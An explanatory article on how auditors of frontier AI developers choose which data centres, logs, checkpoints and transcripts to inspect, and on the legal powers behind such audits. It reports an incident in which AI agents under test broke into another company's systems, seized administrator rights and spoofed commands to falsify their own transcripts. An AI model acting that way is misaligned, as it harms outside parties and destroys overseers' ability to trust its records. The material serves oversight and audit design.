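# On-site audits of frontier AI developers: how auditors choose which facilities and records to inspect

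## What an on-site audit is and what there is to inspect

In an on-site audit of a frontier AI developer, outsiders work on the company's premises, or in the data centers it uses, to check its claims about its AI models and how it manages their risks. The auditors read documents and computer records, question staff and sometimes inspect the machines. Most of these audits rest on an agreement with the company, and the terms vary by company.

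An on-site audit involves far more material than anyone can read. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices to find out how the agents had behaved. Their account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The agents had turned one data store into a message board, and it held about 20 million files and directories. The researchers also had some 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). They handed most of the reading to other AI agents and did not notice some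 of those agents' mistakes for a while. A whole company has even more material than this one incident produced in a few days, so what an audit can establish depends on which places and records someone chooses to inspect.

### Training runs, compute and checkpoints

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, May 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples of frontier models.

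A frontier AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted during training. Chips run the model on a batch of examples, compute how far its output is from the target, shift every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeat with the next batch. A training run is one continuous job, or a linked series of jobs, in which many chips do this together, often for weeks or months. At intervals, the software saves a copy of all the parameters, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not wipe out the work. Checkpoints are especially useful to auditors because they preserve the model as it was at one moment, and anyone with access can test them later.

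Compute is the computing work that the chips do. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with one trillion parameters (10^12) on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13) takes about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count toward this estimate.

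### Evaluations, audits and inspections

In an evaluation, the evaluator sets a model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and measures how well it does. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send queries and read the output. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model's internals, including the ability to retrain it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often got only black-box access, and had days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

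Deeper access helps with some audit questions more than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see. Queries and size mattered more than access to the internals for estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently, but access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another. Both tests used small classifiers that the researchers had built themselves, so the results are only suggestive for frontier models.

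An audit checks claims and practices against a standard, such as a law, an industry norm or the company's own safety policy. For example, a company might promise to test every new model for skill at cyberattacks before release. An evaluator runs such a test, while an auditor checks whether the company ran its tests as it described them, whether it released the same version it tested, and whether the people with authority to stop the release had seen the results. An audit can include evaluations, but a good score doesn't establish any of those things.

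*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers auditors who report to the company's own board, but its division of the work also suits external auditors. Model-level audits cover what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. System-level audits cover the access controls, logging, monitoring and weight protection around the model. Governance-level audits cover who makes decisions, who can object and how warnings reach senior leaders. Findings about a model cost the most to produce and go out of date fastest, because new attack techniques and new versions keep arriving. Findings about governance last longer and cost less, but they are the least direct evidence about the model, which is the source of the danger.

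An inspection is a physical examination of a place or thing, or an examination that the inspected party cannot decline. Nuclear safeguards are the usual model. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and combines them with site visits, remote cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to verify compliance with rules on AI chips, extends the idea to periodic or surprise visits to data centres, chip factories and chip stores. The power to require such a visit must come from law or contract.

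The six days at OpenAI fit none of these terms neatly, and METR's own word, "investigation", is the right one. Goyal and colleagues point out that the researchers worked through seven questions fixed in advance, could not query the main model behind the breach, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information from their report. The researchers had no power to compel anything and no standard to judge the company by. Their scope did not include assessing whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate.

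### Where an auditor works

"On-site" can mean an office, a secure reading room or a data centre, and an auditor finds different evidence in each.

An auditor in a developer's office has a desk, a company laptop and an account on the internal network. Anthropic announced such an arrangement on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* described their access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. According to the company's list, quoted by the blogger thezvi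 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, these assessors may receive checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with the staff responsible.

Conversations with staff are a large part of what auditors gain from visiting an office. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke with nine of the company's researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had put together the datasets it handed over. A file doesn't come with an explanation of how it was selected, but auditors on site may be able to ask the person who ran the search.

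A secure reading room suits a smaller set of more sensitive documents. Charnock and colleagues list the usual safeguards from other industries, including on-site rooms for document review, escorts, background checks on personnel, and audit trails that record which files a visitor opened. An auditor might use the room to read a full safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose) or a description of the model's architecture that the company would never send by email. The drawback is that the company chooses which documents to put in the room, and the auditor may have no way of knowing what it left out.

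A data centre holds chips, cables, cooling plant, electricity meters and locks. It is the only one of these places where an auditor can count hardware by hand, but it is probably the worst for learning why people made the decisions they did.

The data centre may also belong to another company. OpenAI trained its earlier large models in Microsoft's data centres, and Anthropic has trained on chips that belong to Amazon and Google. A large site costs billions of dollars and can take years to plan, build and connect to the grid, while a cloud company that already owns one can rent out capacity much sooner. Some cloud companies have also invested in the developers they host. The evidence an auditor needs is therefore split between companies. The developer knows what each job was for, the cloud operator knows which chips it rented out and for how many hours, and the building's owner, sometimes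 a third company, has the meter readings and entry records. A developer's consent to an audit does not give the auditor access to sites that other companies own. The cloud operator's invoices are a stronger check than the developer's own records because the developer did not write them, though an operator that has invested in the developer is not entirely neutral.

### The records and what they can test

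Gomez and colleagues sort the information an auditor might read into structural (policies, organisation charts), procedural (internal reports, designs of controls), operational (interviews, incident records) and technical (logs, code, monitoring systems). The table below is arranged by the object inspected instead. A scheduler, in the second row, is the program that assigns jobs to chips.

| Facility or record | Claim it can test | Who creates it | How it could be incomplete |
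|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and chip inventories | How many chips of which type the developer can use, and how well it guards them | The site owner or cloud operator; the developer for chips it owns | Easily, at the level of the whole company: a list of sites omits any site that nobody declared. Within one building, gaps are harder to hide |
| Scheduler, billing and power logs | Which jobs ran on which chips, when and for how long; how busy the site was | Scheduler: whoever runs the cluster. Bills: the cloud operator. Power: the site owner or utility | Job labels are free text and can mislead. Bills cover hours and not purpose. One meter may serve many tenants |
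| Checkpoint registries | Which versions of a model exist, and which of them became the released product | The developer's training software, with entries by staff | Easily: staff delete old copies to save space, and a copy in another store may never enter the registry |
| Training and evaluation logs | Whether a run used the stated data and settings; whether tests took place as reported | The developer's software | Moderately: failed or repeated runs may drop out, leaving only the best result |
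| Agent transcripts | What an AI agent did, and what reasoning it wrote down | The software that runs the agent | Easily: restarts lose passages, times may be missing, and an agent may tamper with its own record |
| Safety cases | Whether the company's argument for safety holds up | The developer's safety staff | Easily: the writers want to persuade and may leave out contrary evidence |
| Decision minutes | Who approved a release or a training run, and what they knew | Committee secretaries and managers | Easily: people settle matters in private talk, and minutes seldom preserve doubts |
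| Incident tickets | Whether staff noticed, reported and fixed failures | Engineers and automatic alarms | Easily: a failure that nobody noticed has no ticket, and a mild label can bury a serious one |
| Staff interviews | Whether daily practice matches written policy | The employee and the auditor together | Easily: memories fade, employees may fear for their jobs, and the company may propose whom to meet |

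Nearly every row lists the developer or its software in the third column. The exceptions are the bills, the meters and parts of the chip inventory. These records are coarse, and can show an auditor that the company used a great many chips in March but not what it used them for. The company controls the detailed records, so auditors check the two kinds against each other. Matching a developer's chip capacity to its reported uses is called compute accounting.

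Agent transcripts are the newest kind of record, and METR's team measured the gaps in theirs. The team drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts contained a bit over 90% of that activity, by the team's estimate, because most were incomplete. Some passages were lost when containers (the sealed software environments in which agents run) reset, and an unknown share of transcripts stopped early. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the team reconstructed the times of individual actions and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

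The agents under investigation had access to parts of their own record, and some falsified it. Over 7% of the transcripts contained spoofed commands, where the transcript displayed one command but the agent had run another. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR did not find larger ones but could not rule them out, and added that successful tampering might leave no trace in the transcript. The message board's contents are also open to doubt, because OpenAI copied them on 20 July and, by its own account, agents had obtained administrator rights on the cluster that ran the board by 19 July. These problems could arise without bad faith by OpenAI, which attested that it had redacted nothing from the transcripts.

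### What a walk through a data centre proves

Suppose a developer says it trained the trillion-parameter model described above in one data centre, using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and lets an auditor walk through the facility. The figures below are illustrative round numbers.

The auditor counts 50,000 chips, reads the model number on a sample of them and compares serial numbers with the inventory. Say they are Nvidia H100s, which perform at most about 10^15 FLOP a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The ceiling on what the hall can do is then

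chips × peak speed × time = 50,000 × 10^15 × time, or 5 × 10^19 FLOP for every second.

Real training runs fall well short of the peak, because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40% of peak the hall delivers 2 × 10^19 FLOP a second and the run takes six million seconds, about 69 days. The developer's claim is feasible. If the developer had said three weeks, the count would have exposed a problem, since even at full peak the run needs 28 days. (Unless it used 8-bit numbers, which roughly double the chip's speed. The auditor has to ask.)

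Electricity gives a second bound. Each chip draws perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, network and cooling, so the hall needs around 70 megawatts, and a site with a 20-megawatt connection could not have kept those chips running. The auditor can also follow the cabling to see whether the chips form a single cluster that can work on one job. Visits are best for testing security, because auditors can see for themselves who has a badge, whether the cages lock, and whether a stranger could reach a server and plug something in. These all directly affect whether someone could steal the model's weights.

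None of it establishes what the chips computed. A rack that trains a declared model looks the same as one that trains an undeclared model or runs a model for customers. At 40% of peak, the hall could deliver about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP over a 90-day quarter. The declared run uses 1.2 × 10^26 of that, leaving enough for another run almost a third as large. The chips may also have arrived last week, and another site may have done part of the work. The later stages of training, which shape a model's behaviour, can need far less compute than the first stage and could happen in a much smaller room.

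An auditor can use a visit to refute a claim about a training run or show that the claim is physically possible, but to confirm it the auditor also needs the scheduler's logs, the checkpoints and some reason to believe both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as already deployable, citing an assessment by Barnett and colleagues that found no technological hurdle to periodic visits. It also notes that visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The rating is fair for the visits themselves, but establishing from a visit what was computed is harder, and the technology to do that is missing.

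### The four AI Assurance Levels

An outside audit of an AI company can mean three weeks of querying one model or years of free access to the company's building. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. Each level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, given the auditors' time and access. Charnock's group uses similar labels, AL1 to AL3, but only to grade an evaluator's access to a model, the information provided with it and the time allowed.

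| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Undisclosed systems or runs; practice that departs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
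| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; compute allocation records; safety cases; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; detailed logs and compute accounting; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs, if the compute accounting is adequate | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties; tampering in the chip supply chain | Several million dollars a year |
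| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; short-notice visits; checks on the hardware, including destructive tests of sample chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in long-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal describes its cost estimates as very uncertain, so they are not suitable for budgeting. The assumptions behind each level are more useful. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers direct evidence but assumes that the sampled areas resemble the rest and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. AAL-3 still depends on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Only AAL-4 aims at conclusions that would hold even if a well-funded party tried hard to cheat,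 which is why the proposal compares it with the verification of arms control treaties.

Brundage's group recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026, given some investment. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but guessed that heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes their verdict that the highest levels are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Auditors cannot establish much of what AAL-4 requires by walking through a data centre. Above all, it requires hardware attestation, in which a chip produces signed evidence of its identity and the state it is running in.

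The scale appears not to have changed during the year. In October, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) still described it as running from AAL-1 to AAL-4, with months of deep access from AAL-2 upwards. The paper says that no existing audit scheme tests whether the people in charge understand the systems they are building. At a company where AI does much of the research, an auditor could find the minutes in order and the tickets closed and still not know whether anyone there could explain the work.

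The arrangements of late 2026 are somewhere around the second level of this scale. According to thezvi, Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, which is an AAL-2 length of stay. METR's access at Anthropic goes further in some respects, but it falls short of AAL-3, which requires the authority to examine any system, because METR may not look at the model architecture.

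## Who has the right to choose what is inspected

METR's access at Anthropic is limited because it depends on an agreement, and an auditor working under an agreement sees only what the company has consented to show. A law can change this by giving an auditor or a public authority rights that the company cannot negotiate away. Separating three powers helps show how far a given law does this.

The power to require an audit is separate from the power to set its scope and the power to demand a particular site or record. Setting the scope means deciding which questions the auditor must answer, such as whether the company guards its model weights properly. Someone with the power to demand a site or record can insist on seeing a specific building or the scheduler logs for the second week of March. If a legislature creates only the power to require an audit, the company must hire an auditor but can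 still steer the auditor away from the building or logs that matter.

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Legal basis | Who can require an audit | Who sets its scope | Who can demand a particular record | Right to enter premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The state, every year from 2028 | The statute in outline, the developer's own safety framework in detail | The auditor, if the record is "reasonably necessary" | None |
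| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Developer and auditor, by contract | Nobody, unless the contract allows it | None, since the audit is voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The European Commission, which carries out its own evaluation or appoints experts | The Commission, within the duties in the Act | The Commission, including access to the model and source code | None in these articles |
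| White House Accord | Nobody; the companies promised to hire auditors | Developer and auditor, by contract | Nobody, unless the contract allows it | None |
| US Justice Department memo | Nobody | Not applicable | Nobody under the memo; prosecutors have subpoenas under other law | None under the memo; prosecutors need a warrant |

### Illinois: a yearly audit, with access to "materials"

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Its yearly audit requirement is the first of its kind, with no counterpart in California or New York law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, at 1.2 × 10^26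 FLOP, would qualify. Developers of such models must undergo the audit if they and their affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The state can require an audit, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Act, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, the fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety.

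The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company, but the developer decides what to promise on each topic and sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If the framework commits the company to logging every training run above 10^25 FLOP, the auditor can check whether it did so and has a reason to ask for the logs. The auditor will struggle to find a breach if the company only promises to review large runs "as appropriate". The mandatory audit doesn't directly cover the duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, because that duty is in Section 15.

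The auditor has fairly strong rights to records. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it published under the Act. That phrase is broad enough to cover evaluation logs, incident tickets and the minutes of a release decision, if the developer's framework includes promises about them. However, the Act does not list these records or appoint anyone to settle disputes about what is reasonably necessary. It also does not mention interviews with staff or tests on the model itself, even though the auditor must assess whether the developer has given its senior safety personnel real authority, which is difficult to judge from documents.

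British company law resolves the same problem in the auditor's favour. Under section 499 of the Companies Act 2006, the auditor of a company's accounts has a right of access to its books at all times, and may require officers and employees to supply whatever information the auditor thinks necessary. In Illinois, by contrast, the test is what is reasonable, which the developer can dispute.

The audit clause in the Illinois Act mentions the developer's premises only once, to restrict the auditor. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer may require the auditor to read materials on its premises and may limit note-taking, copying and removal. These limits might prevent an auditor from running search software over a large body of files, or from returning to a sample if a doubt arises a month later. The Act does not give the auditor, the Attorney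 General or the responsible state agency a right to enter an office or a data centre.

The Act provides only weak remedies when a company refuses to hand over a record. Refusal is not among the violations that carry a penalty. Failing to have a third party perform the required audit is, so the Attorney General, who alone can sue, could argue that an audit without the necessary materials does not count. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million or more. A company that skipped its first audit might therefore pay no more in penalties than it saved in fees, although it would also face publicity.

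The report is probably the auditor's best protection. It must describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a copy with "appropriate redactions" and send it to the state. An auditor who never saw the compute logs can say so in the report, and readers should be able to see that in the published copy unless the developer successfully argues that the passage is a trade secret.

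State officials who wanted to choose sites themselves would have little information to work from. From 2027 a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement giving its main business address, its offices in Illinois, its larger owners and its contact persons. Data centres are not among the listed items, but the agency may be able to ask for them because it can prescribe the statement's form and the information required.

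### California: rules for auditors, and no duty to be audited

California began by regulating auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, neither of which requires a developer to have an audit, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will bar anyone without registration from selling or conducting covered AI audits in the state, meaning audits that assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must describe the audit's scope and limitations, so readers can learn what the auditor did not examine.

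SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above registration. The state's Government Operations Agency can designate an auditor as an Independent Verification Organization (IVO) if the auditor demonstrates expertise in assessing AI risks. This status certifies that the auditor is competent but gives it no power over any developer.

An audit may help a developer that is sued over harm a model caused. An audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome of such a case. Mondaq reads this to mean that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though the exact meaning remains unclear. This gives developers a reason to commission an audit, but it could also encourage them to commission a narrow one, because the developer sets the scope and gains most from a clean report. How much a narrow audit helps in court will depend largely on whether judges read the report's page on limitations.

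Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September, brought forward the work on the two laws, with criteria for IVOs due by 1 May 2027. It also requires the agency to consult national experts and make a recommendation by 16 November 2026 on whether placing IVOs on site at frontier developers would be feasible and effective. The same study must consider independent verification of the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The order does not itself give auditors access to developers' sites, and a binding duty on developers to admit them would probably need a new statute.

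Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its legislature passed HB 797, which directs a state commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation, according to the advocacy group Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A bill could follow in early 2027.

### The European Union: strong powers over records and models

The EU's AI Act gives a public authority, the European Commission, all three powers, at least over records and models. The Commission enforces the Act's rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks.

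Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to hand over the technical documentation the Act requires it to keep, and any further information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission must give the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. It can therefore ask for a particular record, such as the log of one training run, provided it can explain why the record is relevant to a duty in the Act.

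Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and may request access to the model through an API (an interface through which other programs query the model) or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, several hundred times the Illinois maximum. Under the Act's timetable, these powers apply from 2 August 2026.

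Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act give the Commission no right to enter premises. The legislators probably left this out on purpose, because the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, does include such a right. Its Article 69 allows the Commission to inspect the premises of very large platforms, examine their records and demand explanations of their algorithms. Article 92 of the AI Act leaves the detailed arrangements for evaluations to implementing acts, the Commission's secondary rules, but these can only fill in the procedure for powers that the AI Act already grants.

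The AI Office has an indirect route to on-site inspection when a company builds both a general-purpose model and a product that runs on it, such as a chatbot. Article 75 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the product. Under Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020 on product compliance, those powers include unannounced on-site inspections and entry to business premises. An official could in principle use them to check whether the chatbot complies with the Act. Using them to examine how the company trained the underlying model would be hard to justify, since the Office's authority under Article 75 concerns the product. EU officials also can't enter a data centre in Texas without American consent, though they can request documents from any provider that wants to keep selling in Europe, wherever it is based.

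These powers belong to the Commission and the experts it appoints. They give private auditors no right of access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that the Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers engage outside evaluators.

### The White House Accord: a promise to hire an auditor

US federal policy relies on the companies' consent. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to scrutinise frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that he called "self-policing".

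The accord, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), describes four layers. Each company will put internal controls on its models, have an internal team check the controls, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and name a board committee to receive the reports. The external auditor will assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This does not fix the audit's scope, because the company decides what its controls are intended to do, and a company with few controls gives an auditor little to assess. The accord does not mention data centres, compute logs or any other site or record that an auditor may demand to inspect.

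The accord has no penalties or supervising agency, and it doesn't specify what auditors must test or who they will be, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. They also committed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same day. Because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, each one may have only the company's own description of its controls to work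 from for the first weeks. The December wording is looser than September's, since "monitor model safety" could mean testing the model, reading the company's test results, or sitting in on meetings.

People in the audit trade noticed the gap before the December meeting. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. In her example, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that rules are needed partly to protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones.

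Both firms sell audits. Schellman provides the accredited assurance that Desai recommends, so a rule requiring accreditation would bring it business. Desai is still right that the definitions are missing, which anyone can check by reading the one-page text.

Nonprofit evaluators have had similar trouble with scope. SecureBio, which tests models for dangerous biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release. It received four and cut back its assessment, according to a SecureBio disclosure quoted by NPR. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and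 specify how extensive they must be.

NPR reported at the time that no such law existed. The Illinois Act only partly fills the gap, since an auditor could complete the compliance audit it requires without testing a model. The accord is also unlikely to displace the Illinois audit, because it is voluntary. Illinois lets a developer comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it requires independent audits of at least roughly equal strength.

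### The Justice Department memo: a test of records, after the event

On the day of the December meeting, Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a memo about the records that companies keep of their AI systems. The guidance applies to companies that develop, deploy or use AI, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026). Trump has ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The guidance concerns compliance programmes, the internal systems companies use to try to prevent and detect crime. Prosecutors consider the quality of a company's programme when deciding whether to charge it.

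Blanche directed prosecutors to evaluate whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did, and what the AI system did. The memo's sample questions include whether independent personnel could rebuild an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). The memo also specifically addresses zero data retention, in which the provider of an AI model does not store prompts and outputs. Prosecutors are to consider whether that choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence.

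METR's team faced much the same question at OpenAI, but it was there by invitation and before any finding of wrongdoing. A statutory auditor in Illinois will arrive every year, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. Blanche's questions arise only when prosecutors are already investigating a possible offence. The prosecutors assess the company's records to make a charging decision, which doesn't give any outside auditor access to those records.

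The Justice Department's memo on corporate use of AI does not require companies to keep records. It "creates no new legal obligations" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*) and leaves companies free to choose their own testing methods and record-keeping. The department also disclaimed any role as a "general regulator" of AI.

Prosecutors have powers that auditors lack. A grand jury subpoena can compel a company to produce a named record, and a search warrant allows agents to enter a building if a judge finds probable cause that it contains evidence of a crime. Both powers depend on a suspected crime. A developer that broke its own safety framework, or left a large training run out of a voluntary disclosure, might have committed no federal crime, in which case prosecutors would have no grounds for a warrant.

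The memo may still help auditors indirectly. Prosecutors may give a company credit for a serious compliance programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct, and early detection followed by self-reporting counts in the company's favour. A developer's lawyers now have a reason to argue for keeping agent transcripts and decision records that engineers would otherwise delete to save space. Auditors could later ask for these records if the contract or the statute allows it.

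## Checking a developer's disclosures against its compute logs

Auditors can start with the developer's own disclosures when deciding which records to request. If a developer says it tested a model before release, it should have test logs from before the release date. If it reports how much compute it used, the jobs in its logs should add up to that figure. After checking each claim this way, auditors can look for computing work that no disclosure mentions.

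### What developers disclose and to whom

California's main disclosure law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025. The text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Like the Illinois Act, SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and places its heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer may include this information in its system card, the document that many companies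 already release with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. The public does not receive these summaries. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. That duty may matter more to an auditor than the publication itself, because a fuller version should exist and the auditor can ask for it.

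SB 53 does not require developers to report training compute. But a large developer that releases a model without a transparency report implicitly claims that the model took no more than 10^26 operations to train, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Nobody can check this claim from published documents.

In the European Union, providers must estimate their models' compute. They must notify the AI Office within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk, and must keep records of how they made the estimate, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can also sign a voluntary EU code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories document each model on a standard template,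 with details including computational resources and energy consumption, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that build products on the model should receive their part of the template without asking. The AI Office receives its part only on request, according to the template itself, the *Model Documentation Form*.

Two other kinds of disclosure, risk reports and questionnaires, have no fixed format. In a risk report, a developer argues at length how dangerous its models are and whether its safeguards are good enough. In a questionnaire, the developer privately answers questions written by the auditor. Questionnaires are less visible than system cards but often more useful, because the developer can't choose which topics to leave out.

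The table pairs each disclosure with an invented example of a claim, and with the records that should exist if the claim is true.

| Disclosure | Who receives it | Example of a claim | Records that should exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | We repeat our cyberattack tests each time training compute grows fourfold | Running compute totals for each model, and evaluation jobs in the scheduler log at those points |
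| Transparency report or system card | The public | Outside evaluators tested this model before release | Access logs for the evaluators' accounts, and the identity of the checkpoint they used |
| Internal-use summary | California's Office of Emergency Services | Staff use the model only with monitoring switched on | Usage logs for internal accounts, with the monitor's alerts |
| EU model documentation | The AI Office, on request | Training took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Training jobs with chip counts, hours and utilisation; electricity bills |
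| Risk report | Usually the public, with redactions | No model in development is far more capable than the released one | The checkpoint registry and the list of current training jobs |
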